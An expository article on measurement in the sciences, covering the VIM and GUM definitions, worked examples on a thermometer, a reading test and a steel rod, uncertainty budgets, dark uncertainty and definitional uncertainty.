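# Measurement uncertainty and the concept of measurement across the sciences

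## What a measurement consists of

Measurement is the process of finding out by experiment what value a property of an object has, such as how long a rod is, how much sodium a patient's blood contains, or how well a child reads. Scientists do not all mean the same thing by the word. A physicist measures the mass of a proton and a psychologist measures a child's intelligence by procedures that appear to have little in common, and philosophers have reached little consensus on how to define measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. The sciences also differ in how they state their uncertainty about a result, and in what they do when nobody has specified exactly what to measure.

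Metrology is the science of measurement, and metrologists work from two shared texts. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, known as the VIM from the initials of its French title, gives agreed definitions of the field's terms in English and French. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, is a manual for working out the doubt in a result and reporting it in a form that others can use. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organizations, maintains both. According to the minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), 454 international standards refer to the VIM and 747 refer to the GUM.

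The third edition of the VIM, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reissued as *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), defines measuring as obtaining by experiment one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. The draft of a fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went out for a vote that year with the same definition.

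### One reading of a thermometer

A beaker holds 100 grams of hot water, and someone wants to know how hot it is. They have a mercury thermometer with no degree marks, only a millimetre ruler fixed beside the tube.

When we measure the temperature of a beaker of water, the water is the object and temperature is the property. In Luca Mari's encyclopedia entry *Measurement*, an object is anything that has properties, so a person or a company is also an object. Not every object has every property. An electron has an electric charge, but the Moon, in one of Mari's examples, has no reading comprehension ability. Temperature is also a quantity, because temperatures can at least be ordered, so that one beaker is hotter than another, colder, or equally hot. The word "temperature" can mean the general property or the particular temperature of this water at this moment, and we measure the particular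 one.

Metrologists call the quantity to be measured the measurand, which the OIML text defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The second edition of the VIM defined it as the "particular quantity subject to measurement", but the quantity an instrument responds to may not be the one its user wants to know. Suppose an engineer needs the length of a steel rod at 20 °C and the workshop is at 23 °C. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths per degree, so a one-metre rod will be about 0.036 millimetres too long, however carefully the engineer measures it. The engineer has measured a different quantity from the intended one and has to correct for the difference. A 2014 annotation to JCGM's online entry *measurand* explains that the newer wording names the two quantities separately so that a calculation can lead from one to the other.

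The same problem arises with the beaker. Suppose the measurand is the temperature of the water just before the thermometer goes in, and that this temperature is 60.0 °C. The thermometer starts at 20 °C, and its bulb takes up as much heat per degree as half a gram of water. The bulb and water settle at 59.8 °C. The thermometer has therefore cooled the water it was meant to measure by 0.2 °C, a change that is easy to calculate.

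The mercury comes to rest 115.7 millimetres above a mark near the bulb. That height is the indication, meaning what the instrument shows before anyone converts it into a value of the measurand. It is a length. To get from a length to a temperature one needs some account of how the thermometer works, and for this instrument the account is simple. Mercury swells when it warms, glass swells much less, and the extra mercury has nowhere to go but up the narrow bore. In symbols,

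rise of the column = V × (m − g) × change in temperature / A

where V is the volume of mercury in the bulb, m and g are the fractions by which mercury and glass expand per degree, and A is the cross-section of the bore. With a bulb of 200 cubic millimetres, a bore of 0.02 square millimetres and a difference in expansion of 0.00016 per degree, the column climbs 1.6 millimetres for each degree.

This is an idealized model of the instrument. It assumes that mercury and glass expand evenly over the whole range, that the bore is equally wide all the way up, and that the mercury has reached the temperature of the water. It also includes dimensions that no glassblower controls well enough, since a slightly wider bore would make every reading wrong.

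So instead of trusting the calculated 1.6, one calibrates. JCGM defines calibration as an operation in two steps. The first relates reference values, supplied by measurement standards, to the instrument's indications. Here that means standing the thermometer in melting ice, which is at 0 °C, and finding the column at 20.0 millimetres, then standing it in water boiling at normal atmospheric pressure, very nearly 100 °C, and finding it at 180.0. The second step turns the relation round, so that it runs from indication to result:

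temperature = (height − 20.0) / 1.6

This is the calibration function. For a height of 115.7 it gives 59.8 °C.

The model has not dropped out. Two reference points fix two points on a curve, and any number of curves pass through both. What picks out the straight line is the assumption that mercury expands evenly in a bore of constant width. If the bore widened halfway up, the thermometer would be right in ice, right in boiling water and wrong in the beaker. Careful laboratories calibrate at more than two points, which narrows the room for error, but between one point and the next somebody is still relying on a picture of what the mercury does. (How anyone checked that picture before there were trustworthy thermometers is a long story in the history of physics.)

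The calibration function gives the temperature of the bulb, but the measurand was the temperature of the water before the bulb went in, so the last step is to add back the 0.2 degrees, which gives 60.0 °C. Metrologists use the term measurement model for the whole equation that leads to the measurand, including the indication, the calibration function and every correction. Someone who buys a thermometer at a chemist's doesn't see these steps, because the maker has already calibrated it and printed the result on the glass as degree marks.

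In practice, most laboratories calibrate their thermometer by comparing it with a better one rather than by boiling water. A calibration service has compared that thermometer with a still better one, and so on up to a national institute that works from the definition of the kelvin, the unit of temperature. Since the international system of units was revised in 2019, all its units have been defined by fixed values of physical constants. An unbroken chain of calibrations from a result back to a shared reference is called traceability. Because of it, 60.0 °C in Oslo and 60.0 °C in Lima are the same temperature, although the two thermometers have never been compared directly. Mari describes the purpose in social terms, as enabling people in different times and places to interpret the result in the same way.

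The value written in the notebook is a number together with a reference. The reference is often a unit, in which case changing the unit changes the number but not the value. For example, 5.34 m and 534 cm are the same length. According to the ISO/IEC draft, writing that an object's mass is 0.1234 kg means that the mass of the object and 0.1234 times the kilogram are the same mass. Likewise, the notebook entry equates the temperature of the water with a point on a shared scale. A full result would also include the uncertainty, perhaps ±0.3 °C, which can be calculated using the rules in the GUM.

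### The same steps in a reading test

The OIML text assumes that measurement has the same basic principles in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering, but it does not list psychology or education. In *Measurement Across the Sciences*, Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023) look for concepts that apply to all of these fields, and their running examples include reading comprehension ability as well as length and temperature. In a foreword to the book, Robert Mislevy, a specialist in educational measurement, describes the usual chain of reasoning: someone writes a test to draw out a trait that people supposedly have, someone codes what each person does on the test as numbers, and the numbers then pass for values of the trait.

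Here is such a test beside the thermometer. The pupil, the questions and the scale are invented, but ordinary.

| Part | Thermometer | Reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the water in the beaker | a ten-year-old pupil |
| Property | temperature | reading comprehension ability |
| Measurand | the temperature of this water just before the thermometer goes in | this pupil's ability, on the day of the test, to understand unfamiliar prose |
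| Instrument | mercury in a glass tube | 20 questions about short passages |
| Indication | a column 115.7 mm high | 13 right answers |
| Model | even expansion of mercury and glass | a formula linking ability, difficulty and the chance of a right answer |
| Stated value | 60.0 °C | 578 on the publisher's scale |

The pupil's 13 right answers have to be converted to a value for ability, here 578, because the count depends on the questions as well as on the pupil. In the same way, 115.7 millimetres is not a temperature, because the height of the column depends on the thermometer as well as on the water. The same pupil, reading equally well, would get fewer answers right if the questions were harder, and a thermometer with a narrower bore would show a taller column in the same water.

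Test makers get round this with a scoring model. One of the simplest carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each person an ability a and each question a difficulty d, on one scale, and supposes that

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is one half; when ability is one unit higher, it is about 73 per cent. Suppose ten of the 20 questions are easy, with a difficulty of −1, and ten are hard, with a difficulty of +1. Under the model, a pupil with an ability of 0.78 gets 13 questions right on average, 8.6 of the easy ones and 4.4 of the hard ones. The publisher multiplies the ability by 100 and adds 500 to avoid reporting decimals and negative numbers to parents.

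If the pupil then takes another test made up entirely of hard questions, 9 right answers out of 20 correspond to an ability of 0.80, or 580. This is almost the same value as the first test gave for 13 right answers. A measuring instrument should produce this kind of agreement, and it is the strongest reason for putting the test and the thermometer in the same table.

The match is looser for calibration. The publisher estimates how difficult each question is by trying the questions out on some thousands of pupils, and a question that most of them miss gets a high difficulty. A thermometer can be checked in melting ice, which is known to be at 0 °C, but no pupil's reading ability is known before it is tested. The publisher therefore has to estimate the difficulties and the abilities from the same set of answers, assuming that the formula holds. The scale's zero is set by convention, here at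 the average difficulty of the questions. Publishers can tie a new test to an old one by including some of the same questions in both, which gives a kind of calibration chain, but the chain ends at one company's trial group, and a 578 from another company may mean something else. Mislevy calls the ability to calibrate local measures to a common metric a hallmark of physical measurement.

None of this would exclude the test by the VIM's own standards. A steel sample in the OIML text has a hardness of 43.5 HRC, where the letters name a procedure, the Rockwell C test, and not a unit. The number means something only to people who know the procedure, and the same is true of 578. The VIM even lists a patient's reported level of abdominal pain, on a scale from zero to five, as a quantity.

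### What the two cases do not share

If a mercury thermometer and an electrical one differ by two degrees in the same water, a technician looks for a fault. One of them may have drifted, been placed too near the side of the beaker, or had too little time to settle. Nobody concludes that there are two kinds of temperature, because physics also relates temperature to how gases expand, how heat flows and when liquids boil, and a thermometer's readings have to fit those relationships as well as match other thermometers. Thermometers were in use before people had this confidence in them. Mari cites Charles Hutton's mathematical dictionary of 1795, in which reading a thermometer is an "observation" and not a measurement, because only continuous geometric quantities then counted as measurable.

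Suppose two reading tests rank the same pupils differently. Both tests may still be sound. One might ask mostly for facts stated in the passage and the other for what the writer implies, or one might use a passage on cricket, which favours children who know the game. Each publisher can defend its questions as a fair sample of reading, and reading has no reference like the ice bath used to check thermometers. The publishers can calculate abilities to two decimal places and still disagree about what reading ability includes, or whether it is a single ability. According to Mislevy, those who took up measurement in psychology and education tacitly assumed that the property they were measuring existed, and often that it was quantitative. He also objects to justifying the numbers by a loose definition of measurement and then interpreting them as if they had met a strict one.

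People use the word "measurement" for both the beaker and the pupil, and the two procedures have almost the same parts. But people largely agree on what they are measuring only in the case of the beaker.

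## Measurement uncertainty and how it is calculated

A temperature of 60.0 °C is of little use until the reader knows whether its uncertainty is ±0.3 °C or ±3 °C. If a second laboratory gets 61 °C for the same water, the two results conflict in the first case and agree in the second. Until the 1980s, laboratories had no agreed way of calculating this uncertainty. Most now use the method in the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), which treats uncertainty as a description of how much the measurer knows, not of how far the result is from the true value.

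### Error and the true value

The older approach starts from a true value, which a perfect measurement would give. The error of a result is the result minus the true value, and it has two parts. Random error changes from one reading to the next, for instance because the observer's eye is a little higher or lower against the ruler, and averaging more readings reduces it. Systematic error stays the same when the measurement is repeated, so averaging does not reduce it. If the ruler beside the thermometer has slipped by a millimetre, every reading is off by about 0.6 °C, and so is their average.

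Knowing the error in a result would require knowing the true value, and then there would be no need to measure. A laboratory can, however, correct for the effects it has recognised, such as the 0.2 °C by which the thermometer cooled the water, and judge how much doubt remains. People used to state this doubt as a standard deviation for random errors, which is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average, and often as an outer limit for systematic errors. They had no common rule for combining the two.

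Many laboratories also padded the total to be safe. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current text of the GUM, argues against this. An inflated uncertainty can lead customers to buy better instruments than they need or to scrap good products, and a laboratory that uses someone else's padded figure in its own calculation cannot remove the padding.

Classifying uncertainties as random or systematic has a problem, because the same uncertainty can be random at one stage of measurement and systematic at the next. For example, when a calibration service compares an instrument with its standard several times, the readings scatter randomly. The service averages them and writes one correction on the certificate. Any error the scatter leaves in that correction is the same each time the customer applies it, so for the customer it is systematic.

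In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, asked for a common method of expressing measurement uncertainty. Its bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. By early 1979, 21 had replied, and almost all wanted an agreed procedure but differed on which one. Experts from 11 laboratories then met and in 1980 drew up a short recommendation known as INC-1, which became the foundation of the GUM. INC-1 classifies each component of uncertainty by how its size was estimated, instead of by whether it is random or systematic. It expresses every component as a standard deviation and combines them all by the same rule.

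The GUM defines uncertainty as a parameter for "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". Uncertainty in this sense describes the evidence the measurer has. Someone who dips a finger in a beaker and guesses 60 °C may be exactly right, but their uncertainty is still about ten degrees. A careful laboratory with a faulty reference may report an uncertainty of ±0.1 °C for a result that is wrong by two degrees.

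### Type A and Type B evaluation

In an invented example, an engineer wants to know the length at 20 °C of a steel rod that is nominally 100 mm long. The workshop is at 23 °C, and the engineer uses an optical instrument whose scale does not expand when it warms. Ten readings exceed 100 mm by 0.018, 0.011, 0.024, 0.008, 0.019, 0.027, 0.015, 0.021, 0.014 and 0.023 mm. Their average is 100.0180 mm. To get the standard deviation, the engineer squares each reading's difference from the average, adds the squares, divides by nine (one less than the number of readings) and takes the square root, which gives 0.006 mm.

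That is the spread of single readings. The average of ten is steadier, because high and low readings partly cancel, and its standard deviation is

0.006 / √10 = 0.0019 mm

Metrologists call an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation a standard uncertainty. Calculating one by statistical analysis of a series of observations is a Type A evaluation.

Repeating the measurement cannot reveal a fault in the instrument's scale, because the fault affects all ten readings equally. For that the engineer has to rely on a calibration certificate. Type B evaluation covers every method other than the statistics of repeated observations. It converts information from sources such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification, a handbook or experience with similar equipment into a standard deviation. Here the certificate gives a correction of zero, with an uncertainty of ±0.004 mm at k = 2. This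 means that 0.004 mm is two standard deviations, so the standard uncertainty is 0.004 / 2 = 0.0020 mm.

The engineer knows only that the wall thermometer gives the workshop temperature to within ±1 °C. When only the limits are known, JCGM advises treating every value within them as equally probable and any value outside them as practically impossible. For limits of ±a, the average squared distance from the middle is then a²/3, so the standard deviation is a/√3, or 0.58 °C here. If values near the middle seem more likely than values near the limits, a triangular distribution gives a/√6, or 0.41 °C. JCGM also gives a rule for a machinist who thinks there is a 50% chance that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long. Half of a bell curve lies within about two thirds of a standard deviation of its centre, so the standard uncertainty is 1.48 times the half-width of 0.04 mm, or about 0.06 mm.

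A Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A one, because a standard deviation calculated from a handful of readings is only a rough estimate. By JCGM's figures, its relative uncertainty is 76 per cent for two readings, 24 per cent for ten and 10 per cent for fifty. In the engineer's case, the certificate's 0.0020 mm may well be more reliable than the 0.0019 mm calculated from the readings.

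Metrologists still argue about how to allow for this. *Comparison of recent estimators of uncertainty on the mean* (Pernot and Berthet, 2022) discusses a proposed revision of the GUM that would multiply the Type A figure by √((N − 1)/(N − 3)), where N is the number of readings. The factor comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a probability describes a state of knowledge and is updated with new data. For ten readings it is 1.13, which would raise the engineer's 0.0019 mm to 0.0022 mm. For five readings it is 1.41. For two or three the formula gives no answer, which is a problem for the many laboratories that take so few.

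### The uncertainty budget

Three doubts now need to become one. The first step is to write the result as a function of everything that goes into it. A 100 mm steel rod grows by 0.0012 mm per degree, so

length at 20 °C = average reading + instrument correction − 0.0012 × (workshop temperature − 20)

which comes to 100.0180 + 0 − 0.0036 = 100.0144 mm.

Call the result y, the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and the function f. The standard uncertainty of the result, which metrologists call the combined standard uncertainty, follows from the law of propagation of uncertainty:

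u²(y) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ)

The term ∂f/∂xᵢ is the sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes when input i changes by one unit and the others stay fixed. It is −0.0012 mm per degree for the temperature and 1 for the other two inputs. If each input is off by a small amount, the result is off by roughly the sum of those amounts, each multiplied by its sensitivity coefficient. Squaring that sum gives the square of each term plus cross products of different terms. When the inputs vary independently, the positive and negative cross products cancel on average, so the formula contains only the squares.

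An uncertainty budget is a list of the components with the size of each.

| Source of doubt | What the engineer knows | Type | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity | Contribution | Share of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten readings | standard deviation 0.006 mm | A | 0.0019 mm | 1 | 0.0019 mm | 45% |
| Instrument correction | ±0.004 mm at k = 2 | B | 0.0020 mm | 1 | 0.0020 mm | 49% |
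| Workshop temperature | ±1 °C | B | 0.58 °C | 0.0012 mm per °C | 0.0007 mm | 6% |
| Combined | | | | | 0.0028 mm | 100% |

The combined figure, 0.0028 mm, is well below the 0.0046 mm that one gets by simply adding the three contributions. People who have to accept or reject a part usually want a wider interval, one likely to contain most of the values the rod could reasonably have. For them the engineer multiplies by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty. With k = 2 and the unrounded figures it is 0.0057 mm, and the finished result reads

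100.0144 mm ± 0.0057 mm, k = 2

Stating k matters because the next user has to divide the expanded uncertainty by it to recover the standard uncertainty. The interval has about a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the distribution of possible values is close to a bell curve, as it often is when several uncertainty components of similar size add up.

The budget also shows which improvements would reduce the uncertainty most. Taking forty readings instead of ten would reduce the expanded uncertainty to 0.0046 mm, while a perfect thermometer on the wall would reduce it only to 0.0055 mm. Without a better calibration, more readings can't reduce it below 0.0042 mm.

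### Where the formula holds

The formula treats f as a straight line over the range in which each input might lie. This approximation usually works, but it fails for a device JCGM describes that reads the height of a liquid column. If the device's axis leans in any direction, the reading is too long. A lean of half a degree adds 0.0038 mm to a height of 100 mm, as much as the certificate allows for in the rod example. But the sensitivity coefficient is zero at zero lean, so the formula assigns the lean no uncertainty. Keeping higher-order terms fixes this, as does rewriting the model with the lengthening of the reading as an input.

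The formula also requires the inputs to be uncorrelated. When an error in one input tends to accompany an error in another, the cross products no longer average to zero, and the full expression, with cᵢ for the sensitivity of input i, is

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼ u(xᵢ)u(xⱼ)r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum counts each pair of inputs once. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to +1. JCGM's example is a set of ten 1000-ohm resistors that a laboratory has calibrated against one standard with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in a row they make 10,000 ohms. The short formula gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total. The right answer is 1 ohm, because if the standard is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction.

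Correlation can also reduce uncertainty. If the engineer measures two rods with the same instrument in the same workshop and wants only the difference between them, the calibration and temperature errors cancel. The uncertainty of the difference is 0.0027 mm, whereas the short formula would give 0.0040 mm.

### What a correct budget can miss

Even though every line in the rod's uncertainty budget is right, the rod could still be 0.02 mm shorter than the engineer reports. Because of the way polished steel reflects light, the optical instrument may place the rod's edge slightly too far out, and all ten readings would share that offset. If the calibration service used a matt standard, the certificate would not cover the effect, and an engineer who has never heard of it would leave it out of the budget. JCGM warns that a small evaluated uncertainty does not guarantee a small error, because someone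 may have overlooked a systematic effect. JCGM also suggests that the uncertainty of the method itself is perhaps the hardest component to evaluate, since other methods, some not yet invented, might give systematically different results with an equal claim to be right. It recommends measuring the same thing by different methods or in different laboratories.

Chemists have often checked stated uncertainties against the spread of results between laboratories. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) did this for laboratories using the same analytical methods and found that uncertainties calculated with the GUM's approach tended to be substantially smaller than the spread. They called the missing part dark uncertainty. It appears when results disagree by more than their stated uncertainties explain, and it can't be found by examining any single uncertainty budget.

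The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) describes a European exercise in which many laboratories measured the lead in a sample of tuna. The uncertainties they reported implied that their results would have a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual figure, after discounting outliers, was 0.122. The committee attributes the gap partly to errors that are missing from the equation used to calculate uncertainty. To measure pesticide in food, for example, a chemist dissolves it out with a solvent and compares the extract with a standard solution. The equation for the result contains a mass, a volume, a concentration and the ratio of two signals, and an uncertainty budget based on it comes to about 2 per cent. The equation leaves out any pesticide that stayed in the food or evaporated, although analysts know that these losses can be far larger. The committee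 also notes that laboratories test their precision on finely ground, well-mixed samples, which give more consistent results than real ones, and that they know customers tend to pick the laboratory with the smallest reported uncertainty.

The most detailed recent case comes from computer chip manufacturing. In *Titanic overconfidence*, Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology revisited an earlier comparison of three ways to measure the width of lines about 13 nanometres across. One sends electrons through a thin slice of the sample, another scans an electron beam over the surface, and the third infers the width from how a whole field of lines scatters X-rays.

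| Method | Width, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscopy | 12.9 ± 0.3 nm |
| Scanning electron microscopy | 13.4 ± 0.2 nm |
| Small-angle X-ray scattering | 12.6 ± 0.3 nm |

The last two results differ by 0.8 nm, and their intervals are far from overlapping. The combined answer depends on what one assumes about this gap. A common mean model assumes that all three methods measure the same width without bias, and it weights each result by the inverse square of its uncertainty. The rounded figures then give about 13.1 ± 0.15 nm. This uncertainty meets the ±0.17 nm that an industry roadmap calls for by 2028 and recommends reaching by combining methods, but all three individual results lie outside the combined interval.

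Dixson and colleagues prefer a random effects model, in which each result is the sum of the width, an unknown offset specific to the method, and an error consistent with the method's stated uncertainty. They estimate the typical size of the offsets from the disagreement between the results. This dark uncertainty is 0.5 nm, expressed as a standard deviation, while the methods' own standard uncertainties are between 0.1 and 0.15 nm. Their consensus value is 13.0 ± 0.8 nm, so the common mean model can understate the uncertainty by as much as a factor of five.

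The estimate of 0.5 nm rests on only three results, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 nm. The comparison normalized the results to remove scale errors, so these can't explain the disagreement, and the stated uncertainties are smaller than a full budget would give. Possible causes include a slight tilt of the electron beam, mistakes in the physics used to interpret each signal, and ambiguity about what "width" means for a line with sloping sides. Any offset common to all three methods would not show up in the comparison. The stated uncertainties have shrunk as the methods have improved, so dark uncertainty now matters more.

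### Degrees of belief as standard deviations

The table for the rod gives the scatter of ten readings and the engineer's ignorance about a wall thermometer in the same form. Some statisticians and metrologists think this is a mistake. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over many repetitions. Readings can be repeated, so their scatter has a standard deviation in this sense. The offset of one instrument is a fixed number that nobody knows, so it has no frequency distribution.

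The common form can hide how much an interval's coverage depends on the instrument's offset. Suppose the laboratory measures a thousand rods with the same instrument and gives each an interval of ±0.0057 mm. If the instrument's true offset is zero, about 995 of the intervals will contain the length of their rod. If it is 0.004 mm, the edge of the certificate's range, only about 800 will. The 95 per cent figure is an average over all the offsets the engineer considers possible. The laboratory has only one instrument, so its customers will not get that average coverage.

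JCGM replies that probability can equally validly mean how strongly one believes that something will happen. Bets put a number on the belief: someone who would as soon bet on an event as against it, for the same prize, gives it a probability of one half. *A Theory of Measurement Uncertainty Based on Conditional Probability* goes further and holds that the 1980 recommendation makes sense only in Bayesian terms. On a strict frequency view, the engineer couldn't include the certificate's uncertainty in the combined figure, and a reader who took that figure for the whole uncertainty would be assuming that the instrument was perfect. Combining the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't have to hide the difference between them. INC-1 calls for a complete list of components with the method used to evaluate each, and anyone who averages the lengths of a thousand rods has to include the correlation that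 the shared instrument produces. The certificate's 0.0020 mm then stays in the total while the scatter of the readings averages out.

I find this reply convincing for the certificate, because a calibration service has evidence for its ±0.004 mm. It's weaker for the thermometer. The engineer knew only two limits, but the calculation assumes that the temperature is as likely to lie within half a degree of the reading as outside it, which the engineer had no grounds to believe. This hardly matters in the rod's budget, where the temperature accounts for 6 per cent of the total, but it would matter a great deal if an uncertainty estimated this way dominated the budget. The statistician Stark (2022) argues in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* that not all uncertainties can be expressed as probabilities, and that people take a number seriously once a model has produced it, regardless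 of how good the model is.

Part of this dispute can be tested by experiment. *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* urges metrologists to adopt only methods with proven long-term numerical performance, which can be checked by comparing results between laboratories. If stated 95 per cent intervals contained the reference value 95 per cent of the time, the philosophy of probability behind them would matter little in practice. The tuna results and the chip lines suggest that they often don't. The main reason in those cases is that the uncertainty budgets left out some effects, which neither view of probability would have supplied.

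De Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The evaluation of measurement uncertainties and its epistemological ramifications*, defend the concept of error. They object to analysing results purely in terms of degrees of belief, because measurers who correct their data are aiming at something outside their state of knowledge. JCGM itself has moved back in that direction. Its 2023 introduction to the GUM describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. Kacker, in *Operational Measurement Uncertainty and Bayesian Probability Distribution*, complains that JCGM's later documents have brought back the practice that the GUM was meant to replace.

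Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, oppose adopting the 2023 wording in the next edition of the VIM. They question whether any metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts when a list of standard deviations will do. Their more serious objection is to the phrase "the true value", which assumes there is only one. A rod whose end faces are not quite parallel has a slightly different length at each point across its face, and unless someone has specified where to measure, none of those lengths is the single true one.

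## Definitional uncertainty: when the thing to be measured is not fully specified

Suppose the engineer's steel rod has a 10 mm square cross-section and one end face is tilted by a little over a tenth of a degree. One edge of the rod is then 0.020 mm longer than the opposite edge. The engineer took all ten readings at the middle of the face and reported 100.0144 mm, but the rod is about 100.004 mm long at one edge and 100.024 mm at the other. All three values fit the measurand, "the length of the rod at 20 °C".

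The JCGM's VIM defines definitional uncertainty as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". A note to the definition adds that this is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that measurand can achieve in practice. Changing any detail of the definition changes this minimum. The GUM uses an older name for the same idea, intrinsic uncertainty.

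JCGM (2008) illustrates definitional uncertainty with the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. Someone measures the sheet at one spot with a micrometer and corrects the reading for the micrometer's calibration, the actual temperature and the slight compression from the jaws. The result is the best estimate of the thickness at that spot. The thickness at another spot would be different but would fit the definition equally well, because the definition doesn't specify where to measure.

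### Why a better instrument does not help

JCGM concludes that a complete description of a quantity would take an infinite amount of information, so any definition must leave something out. The thickness of a sheet of material, for example, might depend on the air pressure, the humidity and how the sheet is supported. JCGM's example of a careful definition is the speed of sound in dry air at 273.15 K and 101,325 Pa, with the proportions of nitrogen, oxygen, argon and carbon dioxide given to four or five decimal places. Even this definition is idealized, because it refers to infinitely wide, flat waves of vanishingly small amplitude, which no laboratory can produce.

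If a property varies with a condition that its definition leaves open, several values satisfy the definition. A rod, for example, may have several lengths that all fit the definition of the length to be measured. Measuring each one more accurately doesn't show which is intended. Only the person who wants the measurement can settle that, by making the definition more specific. Better instruments tend to expose the problem, because they can detect differences in the rod's length that are too small to see with a ruler marked in millimetres.

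Mari (2016), in *Definitional Uncertainty*, describes a supplier who measures the thickness of a sheet and ships the sheet to a customer, who gets a different value. Both use ideal micrometers that make no errors. The sheet may have changed on the way, but the two may also have measured it in different places, in which case neither has a mistake to correct.

JCGM recommends defining the measurand in enough detail that the remaining doubt is negligible at the accuracy required, so a carpenter who needs the rod's length to the nearest half millimetre can ignore the leaning face. JCGM admits that this isn't always practicable, since people leave out conditions that they wrongly assume have a negligible effect. The *NIST-ASME Workshop on Uncertainty in Dimensional Measurements* (2001) lists insufficiently defined measurands in some standards among the field's problems. Its example is ISO 1101,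 a standard for stating on engineering drawings how far a part's shape may deviate from the ideal.

### The rod's budget again

If every point on the rod's face is equally acceptable for measuring its length, the length is equally likely to lie anywhere within 0.010 mm of its value at the middle. By the rule for limits, the standard uncertainty is 0.010/√3 = 0.0058 mm, about twice the earlier budget's total of 0.0028 mm. Combining the two in the usual way gives 0.0064 mm.

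| What the engineer does | Combined standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Measures the length at the middle of the face | 0.0028 mm |
| Measures "the length" | 0.0064 mm |
| Measures "the length", with unlimited readings | 0.0061 mm |
| Measures "the length", with unlimited readings and perfect instruments | 0.0058 mm |

Averaging more readings does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from leaving the point of measurement unspecified. Suppose the engineer moves the rod a little between readings, so that they fall at random places on the face. The readings scatter more than before, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 mm, and the standard deviation of their average is less than 0.003 mm. The smaller figure applies to the average length over the face, which is a different measurand from the length at an unspecified point. For an incomplete definition, JCGM recommends measuring at different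 places with the same method and instruments, and using the variance of the results. The relevant spread is the one between places, which does not shrink as the engineer measures at more places.

The 0.0058 mm also depends on decisions that nobody would think to write down. Machinists usually bevel sharp edges. A bevel that makes the rod 0.2 mm shorter at the very edge makes the lengths across the whole end vary ten times as much. Every engineer would exclude the bevel from the length, and that adds a detail to the definition.

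### Bores, beakers and chip lines

*On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) shows why the diameter of a bore, a hole machined into a part, is hard to define when the hole is slightly out of round. If diameter is defined strictly by the operation of measuring it, the bore has many well-defined diameters, one for each position of the gauge. But the bore has no diameter in the geometrical sense, because only a circle has one and no physical hole is a perfect circle. In practice, engineers instead model the hole as a circle, and the misfit between the two appears as definitional uncertainty. Better machining reduces the misfit but can't remove it, since the wall of the hole is made of atoms.

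Suppose an oval bore is 19.990 mm across in one direction and 20.010 mm at right angles to it. If every direction counts equally, the standard deviation of its width is 0.007 mm. A more specific definition of diameter can remove this uncertainty. Some standards define it as the diameter of the largest circle that fits inside the hole, which here is 19.990 mm. Mari considers alternatives, such as the average width or even the difference between the largest and smallest widths, and argues that the choice should depend on what people want to infer from the result. To find out whether a piston will pass through a cylinder, for example, one can define the cylinder's diameter as its smallest internal distance and the piston's as its largest external one, so that the piston passes through if the cylinder's diameter is greater.

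This works for oval parts but can fail for others. Boring a ring while a three-jawed chuck grips it can leave the hole with three shallow lobes. Such a hole can have the same width in every direction, yet a round piston only slightly narrower than that width will jam. The inference is safe if the comparison is between the largest circle that fits inside the cylinder and the smallest circle that surrounds the piston. The purpose of the measurement therefore narrows the choice of definition, but finding a suitable one takes some geometry.

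Temperature enters the rod's definition in a similar way. According to Mari, one can either leave a condition that affects the measurand out of the definition and accept a larger intrinsic uncertainty, or include it and measure it. Suppose the workshop's temperature ranges from 15 to 25 °C over the year. If the measurand is simply "the length of the rod", thermal expansion alone makes it uncertain by ±0.006 mm, a standard uncertainty of 0.0035 mm. If it is "the length at 20 °C", temperature contributes only the 0.0007 mm in the earlier budget, but temperature is then a measurand too and needs its own definition.

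Defining a measurand as the temperature of a body, such as a rod, assumes that the body is equally warm throughout, so any differences between its parts add to the definitional uncertainty. Mari and colleagues use this as their standard example from physics in *Measurement Across the Sciences*. The beaker of hot water has the same problem. Water cools fastest at the surface and along the glass, so it might be at 60.4 °C in the middle and 59.4 °C near the side. If every place is treated as equally good, the standard uncertainty is about 0.3 °C, not counting any uncertainty from the thermometer.

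If a liquid's temperature varies from place to place, the obvious remedy is to stir it, which changes the liquid to fit the definition. Makers of gauge blocks, the small steel blocks that workshops use as length references, similarly grind and polish the two end faces until they are very nearly parallel, though they still quote the length at the centre of the face. Doctors can't make a patient's temperature uniform, and readings from the mouth, armpit and rectum differ by several tenths of a degree, so a careful record includes where the temperature was taken.

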